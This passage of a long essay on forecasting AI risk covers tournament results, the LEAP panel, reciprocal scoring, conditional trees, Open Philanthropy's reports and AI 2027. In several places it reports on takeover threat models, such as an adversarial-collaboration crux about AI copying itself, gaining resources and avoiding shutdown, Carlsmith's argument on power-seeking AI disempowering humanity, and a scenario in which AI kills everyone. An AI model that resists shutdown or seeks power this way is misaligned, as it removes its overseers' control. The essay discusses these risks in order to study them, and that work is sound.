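| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts', so the results would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

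Signs of the same error had appeared earlier. Alexander noted in 2023 that, according to a leak, OpenAI had spent $63 million training GPT-4. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million.

The experts' better results on AI may not come from a better understanding of it. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate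 only in AI, where progress was fast.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. FRI's careful selection of participants therefore mattered much more than whether it chose specialists or people with a forecasting record.

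Taking the median of the participants' forecasts also improved accuracy, by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the median forecast did about as well as a participant at the 84th percentile. An organiser who could not identify the best forecasters in advance would have gained a lot by asking everyone and taking the median.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The participants' median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Both rules do well in uneventful years. Strategists mainly want warning of the exceptions, and 38 questions over three years include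 few of them.

FRI had also hoped to use forecasters' short-run accuracy to judge whose views on existential risk deserve more trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on the various long-run risks were all close to zero, so the results so far give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

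The participants in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI has since started a survey that can track how opinions change. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys on what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. The panel is due to run for three years and has more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Panellists can explain their forecasts in writing.

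The survey of April and May 2026 asked about AGI and defined it demandingly. A commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happened at all.

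*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median probability of AGI was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming AGI is developed, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts' probability reaches 75% in 2065, so that expert would reach an even chance overall only in the late 2050s.

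Superforecasters no longer seem as sceptical about AI as they were in 2022. In the XPT, they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, while experts gave 9%. In 2026, their median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. Over nine months, they also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and definitions, but it is consistent with superforecasters having underestimated AI and now correcting their forecasts.

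The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has already checked a few of LEAP's forecasts. In late 2025 it asked experts what the best score would be on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

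A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by solving five. The best earlier models had solved one each, though between them they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast of 14% was still wrong, because the question was about the best score, but the result is weaker evidence about AI progress in general than it looks from the percentages.

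Forecasts of task horizons had a similar result. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, was 1.5 hours for software tasks at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts had nearly been reached with more than seven months of the year left, but they had not yet been shown to be wrong.

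These early results overstate how often forecasts are too low. If someone predicts a best score of 14% for the year, a strong model can exceed it in January, but a forecast of 60% can't be proved too high until the year is over. Any early list of failures will therefore consist of underestimates, even if the panel overestimates just as often. The 2022 questions about test scores had fixed dates, so they are better evidence of a real tendency to underestimate AI.

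Readers found that FRI had misdescribed the answers to a LEAP question that asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress. According to comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected both the report and the forum post that introduced the panel. Publishing the exact wording of the questions helped, because it let critics who had no part in the survey find the mistake.

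### How Metaculus compares

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join, and its users can change their forecasts at any time. In the summer of 2022, while the XPT was running, its users put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 6%, roughly three times the XPT superforecasters' figure. A year later their estimate had risen to 15%, and their estimate for a global catastrophe from any cause had risen from 30% to 38%. Alexander, who compares the figures in Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the Metaculus estimate started higher because the site is popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

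If the XPT superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, it would have gone from about 2% to about 5%. FRI contacted a few of the tournament's forecasters again in May 2023, but most kept their original views. So either Metaculus users were quicker to change their minds after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or the site had attracted new users who were more worried.

This does not show that Metaculus was more accurate, since nobody will know for decades whether 6% or 15% was the better estimate. Metaculus does have a good general record. One reader of FRI's announcement noted that Alexander had singled out Metaculus and a group of forecasters called Samotsvety for strong results in his annual contest. Both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was very small and that one community's influence could explain the pattern.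 The results do at least show that some good forecasters give higher estimates of AI risk and others give lower ones.

Organisers also have to choose between a selected group, as in the XPT, and an open crowd, as on Metaculus. The XPT paid its participants to argue for months, which left a detailed record of their reasons, but their forecasts have not changed since October 2022. Metaculus is open to anyone who wants to take part, and its forecasts stay current. Because AI changes so quickly, a slightly worse forecast from this month may well be more useful than a careful one from two years ago.

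### What the misses count against

The inaccurate forecasts about AI are weak evidence against combining many people's forecasts. In the XPT, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's. Both groups of participants made forecasts about AI that were too low, so they shared an error that averaging could not remove.

However, reporting only the median can leave out the forecasters who turn out to be right. When LEAP's median expert predicted 33% on the hard programming problems by 2030, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. A government preparing for fast progress would want to know this, because it may need to plan even for outcomes that most forecasters think unlikely. Organisers can show this spread by publishing the upper and lower quartiles along with the median, which takes almost no extra work.

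A stronger objection is to how FRI recruited its experts in 2022. McCluskey noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and only about 30 experts answered the main questions on AI risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In addition, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. People with these connections might well give high estimates of AI risk, but it is hard to see why they would underestimate AI's abilities. LEAP's forecasts for the programming test were also too low, even though it recruits prominent AI scientists and people from industry. Poor recruitment may therefore explain some of the disagreement about risk in 2022, but it doesn't explain the underestimates of progress very well.

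The remaining explanation, the difficulty of the field, is probably the most important. Forecasters who rely on past rates of change will guess too low when progress speeds up, as happened with AI in the XPT, and too high when it stalls, as happened with hydrogen. Many AI questions also ask for the best result that any company achieves. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of reaching some score, the chance that at least one will is 65%. A forecaster thinking about how a typical model will improve could easily overlook this.

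FRI wants to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like the programming test and see what they believe about other topics. It could then use LEAP to find exceptional forecasters as well as to average ordinary forecasts, much as the Good Judgment Project did. But AI results tend to surprise people in the same direction at the same time. If a quarter of LEAP's roughly 360 experts and superforecasters are simply optimistic about AI, one year of fast progress would put about 90 people near the top of the rankings. FRI would need slower years, or questions on which optimism is a disadvantage, to find out which of them were skilled.

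## Can forecasting help with questions that will not be settled for decades?

The 2022 tournament's organisers could score forecasts of AI test results within three years, but strategists also want to know about outcomes in 2050 or 2100. Researchers have tried two main ways of getting useful forecasts without waiting that long. One is to score people on how well they predict each other's answers. The other is to look for earlier events that would change a long-run estimate.

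### Why long-run questions are hard to score

Someone who estimates the probability of an event in 2100 will probably never learn whether the estimate was good, so they can't improve with practice. A prize does little to motivate them either, because at 4% interest, $1,000 payable at the end of 2100 is worth about $55 today. Payment by results fails altogether for human extinction. A forecaster who cares only about money should always answer 0%, because nobody will be alive to take the money back if that answer is wrong.

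Very small probabilities are hard to test even over short periods. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives it 1 in 10,000. If the event does not happen, both get almost perfect scores. Even if they gave these same odds for a thousand independent events, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened if the first forecaster were right, and there will be only one transition to advanced AI.

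Definitions can also become outdated. A question writer can define extinction exactly, but a definition of AGI that seems clear now may not fit any of the systems that exist in 2060. Many strategic questions are also about what somebody should do, which no outcome alone can settle.

### Turning a strategic question into forecasts

Before anyone can forecast whether a national AI project would lower the risk of catastrophe, an organiser has to define both terms. "A national project" could mean that by the end of 2030 the American government is spending at least $50 billion a year on a programme that trains the country's most capable models. "Catastrophe" could mean, as it did in the 2022 tournament, that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, with 2100 as the deadline.

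The organiser can then ask for the probability that the project happens, and for the probability of a catastrophe with and without it. Some earlier events are also worth asking about, such as whether a rival state starts its own project within two years, whether outside inspectors can enter the data centres, and whether anyone in the project has the authority to stop a training run.

The forecasts leave out much of the original question. A secret military laboratory and an open civilian programme could both meet the definition, so one forecast averages over projects with very different risks. The forecasts also don't cover who ought to control such a project, or harms that kill nobody, such as a government using AI to stay in power. Someone who cares about these might reject a project even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

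Another problem is that the difference between the two conditional forecasts is not the effect of the project. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may be sure that a mandate would save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying.

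The same thing could happen with a national project. The table gives one forecaster's beliefs, with invented numbers.

| | Intense AI race between states | No intense race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of a national project | 70% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a project | 9% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe without one | 12% | 3% |

This forecaster thinks a project lowers the risk in either situation. But projects mostly happen during intense races, so the correct conditional forecasts are a 7.8% risk if there is a project and 4.6% if there isn't. If somebody imposed or forbade the project regardless of the situation, the risk would be 4.8% with it and 6.6% without it. A minister who took the conditional forecasts as advice would therefore reject a policy that the forecaster expects to reduce the risk.

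Karger and his co-authors suggest asking forecasters to assume that a government adopts the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. This works fairly well for masks, because a government can order people to wear them tomorrow. But nobody can set up a national AI project overnight, and companies and rival states would start to react as soon as one was announced. Forecasters would have to imagine how the project came about, and each might imagine something different. Their forecasts would also be about a hypothetical world, so no event could show who was right.

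### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-run questions, is meant for questions that will not be settled for decades. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If they expect the other group to answer honestly, their best guess at its answer is usually their own honest estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares the accurate answer to a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

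Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an inaccurate answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each earns a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the modelling, the other two must do it as well to win the prize.

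That solution assumes that people who do the work expect each other to reach the same answer. This assumption is doubtful for AI risk, where well-informed people's estimates have differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. If a forecaster finds evidence that the other group has probably missed, they will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That may be enough when the evidence is an obscure article, but it does not help with an argument that only one person has thought of, so reciprocal scoring is a poor way to learn from exceptional thinkers.

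Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. The participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, covering subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, the organisers drew the prize winners by lot.

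The group paid for accuracy and the reciprocal scoring group were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. The median participant scored −0.53 when paid for accuracy, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 under the lottery, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average error (lower is better). On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people said they were, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than payment for accuracy.

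This shows that people will make an effort for such a reward. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the participants had good reason to expect the panel to be close to the truth. On a question about 2100, nobody in either group would have that incentive. We can't tell from the experiment whether the two groups' forecasts would then move closer to the truth or only closer to each other.

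A second study shows how this can go wrong. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low rank given to a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to a three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had considered the best single measure.

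The forecasters also predicted deaths in 2021 if policy did not change. Their median was about 110,000, but the country had nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Agreement between independent teams did not prevent a large error that most of them shared.

### Early events that would change a long-run forecast

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that would tell them something about 2100. Suppose that a national AI project has begun and a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. They think that a rival state would start its own project within two years in 80% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 50% of the others. If the rival does so, Bayes' theorem gives a new estimate of

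(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 7.8%

If the rival does not, the estimate falls to 2.1%.

To compare possible warning signs, researchers calculate the value of information, which is how much uncertainty a forecaster expects the answer to remove. The uncertainty of someone who gives an event a probability of p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is 0 when the forecaster is certain and 1 when p is 50%. In the example, it is 0.286 before the rival acts. Afterwards it will be either 0.394 or 0.145, with a probability-weighted average of 0.273. The forecaster therefore expects the rival's decision to reduce their uncertainty by less than 5%, even though it would be major news. The expected reduction can be even smaller for an event that would change the estimate enormously but is very unlikely.

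*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find events that score well. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that was reasonably likely to happen by a date such as 2030 and would raise their estimate a lot. Next, they named another such event for a later date, assuming the first had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of how the estimate changes along each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

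Eight superforecasters then judged a selection of these questions alongside popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best of them was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from doing things like voting, travelling or accessing their money. Learning the answer would remove 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

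If this happened, the superforecasters would raise their estimate of extinction risk about 13-fold, from 0.25% to 3.4%. A separate group of experts who were more worried about AI would roughly double theirs, from 17% to 32%. The experts' estimate would then be nine times the superforecasters' instead of 67 times, but the gap between them would grow from 17 to 29 percentage points.

The comparison with popular questions is probably too favourable. The same eight people had already screened the 75 questions, and most of those that reached the final comparison had done well in that round. The popular questions had not been screened this way, and the people who wrote them may have cared only about the events themselves. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that a single enthusiastic rater could push a question up the ranking, and that the process took a lot of work.

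A good warning sign isn't necessarily a good target for policy. The researchers did not ask whether each event would cause extinction or only signal it. If an event is only a signal, a government that banned it might not reduce the danger.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

After the 2022 tournament ended in disagreement about AI, FRI organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI took part in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists, found mainly through recommendations from the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

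The sceptics first read essays that made the case for concern, and most attended sessions with specialists in AI risk. All 22 participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

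The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This covered extinction and a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this and some related questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
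| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

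Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Each group could summarise most of the other's arguments, although one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The crux that would reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and his co-authors illustrate this crux with a typical pair of participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

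Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and would barely change that whether or not METR reached this conclusion. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% if METR did and lower it to 19.4% if it did not. The conclusion would therefore widen the gap between them, but both thought METR was more likely not to reach it, so they could expect the gap of 22.7 percentage points to shrink by about one point, or 5%.

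The figure is so small partly because of how probability works. If Yael is consistent, her present estimate is already the average of the estimates she might hold later. If the calculation used her 31.5% probability for METR's finding, the expected gap would not shrink at all. It shrinks only because the calculation uses 22%, a compromise between her figure and Blake's 15%. A Forecasting Research Institute summary makes the related point that if one question could be expected to settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

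The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all if they knew the outcome on two popular topics: whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

For each group, the most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030, and the concerned group's was whether well-known AI safety researchers would become less worried. If at least three of five named researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. These answers show whom each group trusts, but not what would change the minds of those people.

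The collaboration also produced a real example of the problem with conditional forecasts. The median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if a set of AI regulations passed and about 28% if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants also considered what it would reveal about the world if the regulations passed. New laws might be a sign that governments had become more careful in general, or that AI had done something alarming. We therefore can't conclude that the participants expected regulation itself to reduce the risk by ten percentage points.

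The two sides came much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included, besides extinction, a 50% fall in population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. This suggests they disagree less about whether AI could go badly wrong than about when and how badly. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. However, FRI lengthened the period and widened the list of harms at the same time, so we don't know which change mattered more. Nobody can check a thousand-year forecast either, so the agreement is not evidence that an estimate of 30% or 40% is about right.

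The difference in dates still matters a great deal for strategy. If the sceptics are right, later generations will have centuries to prepare, and a mistake in the next five years will probably not be fatal.

Readers of FRI's summary debated the concerned group's reliance on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the past contains no examples. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that a long argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records is probably too weak to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. Both points are reasonable, but those forecasting records come mostly from short-run questions, where it is usually right to assume that little will change.

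### Who writes the questions, and who uses the answers?

All these methods depend on someone choosing good questions, which is a different skill from answering them. Philip Tetlock has argued that tournament organisers need to value the quality of questions as much as the accuracy of answers. Researchers have good ways to score accuracy but agree much less on how to score questions, and most contests still reward only the answers. GJ Open, for example, ranks forecasters by how much more accurate they are than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

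Organisers can reward questions according to their value of information. In the study of conditional trees, an interviewee could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements of a question's usefulness. Both methods could help find people who are good at writing questions but only average at answering them.

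Neither would be a complete test of that skill. A question about METR's findings is informative only relative to a larger question, such as extinction by 2100, which the organisers had already chosen. If the larger question leaves out something that matters, such as who ends up in control of AI, even a very informative indicator will not cover it. Choosing the larger question is part of disentanglement research, and no scoring rule yet rewards it.

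Sharing whole models instead of single questions may help. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, suggests taking the structure of another person's model and filling in your own probabilities. Two people who did this with the national AI project might find that they agree on the chance of a race and disagree only about whether a project would make it worse. But each would first have to accept the other's way of dividing up the problem.

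In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the question about extinction, and four of the most informative earlier indicators, to public forecasts. Language models can write thousands of forecasting questions, and developers filter out the ambiguous or repetitive ones. The remaining questions are easier to resolve, but the filtering doesn't test whether their answers would change anyone's mind about strategy.

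It is hard to find a decision about AI that long-run forecasts have clearly changed. Some projects have tried to bring forecasters closer to policy. In a two-day workshop in 2023, professional forecasters and specialists assessed ways to reduce AI risk, according to Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional forecasts of policies among its current work. But people who work on forecasting research admit that its influence has fallen well short of their hopes, and that matching such forecasts to what decision-makers need is still difficult.

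*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that better forecasts would save a massive expected number of lives even if they improved only plans for the next one to five years. But forecasts can save lives only if someone acts on them. Before commissioning a survey on a national AI project, an organiser could ask the responsible officials to write down which results would make them change their plans. If they can't name any, the money would be better spent on a different question.

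## What do reviewed reports, small teams and expert panels add?

Forecasters usually answer one question at a time, and somebody still has to combine the answers into an argument about what to do. Researchers have tried three arrangements between the lone thinker and the open crowd: a long report written by one person and reviewed by outsiders, a scenario by a small team that consults widely, and a survey of the evidence by a panel of more than a hundred experts.

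### Long reports by one researcher

Luke Muehlhauser, who published lists of strategic questions in 2012 and 2014, later joined Open Philanthropy, where he argued that the main obstacle to reducing AI risk was a lack of strategic clarity, because nobody could tell which intermediate goals would lower the risk and which would raise it. To address this, he proposed "worldview investigations", reports that give best-guess numerical answers to big questions, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how hard alignment will be.

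Muehlhauser advised researchers to tackle the main question directly and to produce a numerical estimate, even if they could not fully justify it and would have to revise it later. He also advised them to show rough drafts early to people who had done similar work, and to tell readers how confident they were and why.

Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines came to about 355,000 words, or nearly 1,200 pages at 300 words a page. Muehlhauser had come to think that single papers of under 100 pages usually add little to strategic understanding, because they are not thorough enough to persuade people or to build on. He preferred efforts that took one to five years of full-time work, such as Saif Khan's series of papers on the computer chip supply chain. It took about eight papers and two years before Muehlhauser could see that Khan had examined most of the key premises and objections.

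One reader thought this example supported the opposite conclusion, because Khan had published short papers that other people could criticise and combined them only once he could see the bigger picture. The reader argued that research fields normally progress this way, through many narrow contributions that somebody later combines. Muehlhauser replied that this almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers, and that one author or team has to carry the background knowledge from each paper to the next.

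Muehlhauser's rule about length looks too strict. Open Philanthropy's report on power-seeking AI has about 27,000 words, or 90 pages by the same count, and other people have built on it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) condenses the report's argument into four steps and examines the evidence for each. The forecasting group Samotsvety discussed the report section by section over several weeks. But both efforts started from an argument that one author had already completed, which fits Muehlhauser's claim that somebody has to assemble the first full picture alone.

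The reports also contradicted each other. Open Philanthropy's list of staff writings on AI includes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, known as "biological anchors", and Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI would improve. Cotra first estimated that human-level AI would arrive around 2050, and later around 2040, according to *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki page of extracts from Astral Codex Ten. In the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, someone with inside knowledge of the funder recalls that another report implied much later dates than Cotra's and that Davidson's implied much earlier ones. These differences suggest that the funder did not make its authors agree.

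### What reviewers did to one argument

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report on power-seeking AI and finished a draft in April 2021. He asked whether AI systems that seek power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results to get about 5%.

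Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to read the draft and give their own probabilities for each step. The instructions allowed short answers and asked only for rough probabilities. Reviewers could also send comments privately to a colleague of Carlsmith's. Carlsmith answered many objections within the reviews and, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published those whose writers agreed, which an academic economist did not.

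The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of three reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. The last column gives the combined view of a group of superforecasters who answered the same questions in 2022 and 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning AI systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
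| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Aligning them is much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six steps | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
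| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Carlsmith published twelve reviewers' overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median was just under 3% and the mean about 17%, so a funder's conclusion would depend heavily on which average it used. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so neither average represents expert opinion in general.

The steps make it easier to see where people disagree. Aschenbrenner's estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, but they gave identical answers to three of the six questions. On the other three, Aschenbrenner's figures were lower by factors of about 2.6, 2 and 1.9.

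In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that competition would keep a dangerous AI system in check, as it does a powerful state or company. Carlsmith answered that humans compete with each other too, but chimpanzees have still lost power to humans as a whole. Competition among AI systems would protect people only if people and the AI tools they controlled remained competitive. He thought much of the disagreement was about whether they would, which is a narrower and more useful question than whether AI is dangerous.

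Several reviewers thought that splitting the argument into six steps biased the answer. Someone unwilling to give any step more than 80% cannot reach a total above 26%, however worried they are. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI praised the report's reasoning but thought 5% was much too low. A reader of the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen. Carlsmith accepted that splitting a claim can mislead, but replied that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and in positive as well as negative forms.

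The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other as a team. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith notes that they gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three steps of his argument and much lower ones for the last three. They expected misaligned AI but also expected people to contain it. He revised his view only somewhat, because their written arguments had not moved him much, their record on long-run questions was unproven, and the last step was partly a question of ethics.

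According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% about a year after the report, although seven of the twelve reviewers gave estimates below 5%. He may well have been right, but the review process was much better at finding disagreements than at settling them. The reviewers could not make him change his number, and no later event has shown whose estimate was best.

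### A small team that consults widely

Kokotajlo and another of Carlsmith's reviewers, the forecaster Eli Lifland, later wrote a scenario with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* describes how AI systems might overtake people within a few years and how governments and companies might respond. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, the scenario came out on 3 April 2025 with five companion forecasts on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security.

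The *AI 2027* team wrote its story in order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending, then threw this version away and started again. According to the introduction, the team was not aiming for a particular ending. After finishing the first, it added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. In the first ending, an AI system kills everyone. In the second, the American government slows research and puts more effort into alignment, but power still passes to the few who control the AI, as Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* points out.

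About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, and more than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as a president or the head of an AI company and act out how events might unfold. This can reveal moves the writers had not thought of, but the players act within the situation they are given, so even hundreds of players may not question its premises if they are wrong. The team also considered independent forecasts of timelines, the speed of progress and revenue by forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

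*AI 2027* reached many people who would not read a 90-page argument. Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, made a podcast about it and considered its bold predictions worth reading closely. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, recommended it as a way to notice important questions, but warned that nobody can predict the future.

Some critics questioned whether AI could improve itself so fast, or thought that slow adoption would delay its effects and that defenders would have powerful AI too. Others objected that a vivid story by people with impressive credentials makes disaster look inevitable and hides the choices people still have. The second branch only partly answers this objection, because both branches assume rapid progress and differ mainly in how people respond. The team planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios,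 which could answer it better if some started from different premises.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the team's scenario had not been through traditional peer review. Journal review would probably have caught some errors in the companion forecasts. It is less clear how reviewers would have judged the scenario itself, since there is no established method for judging scenarios.

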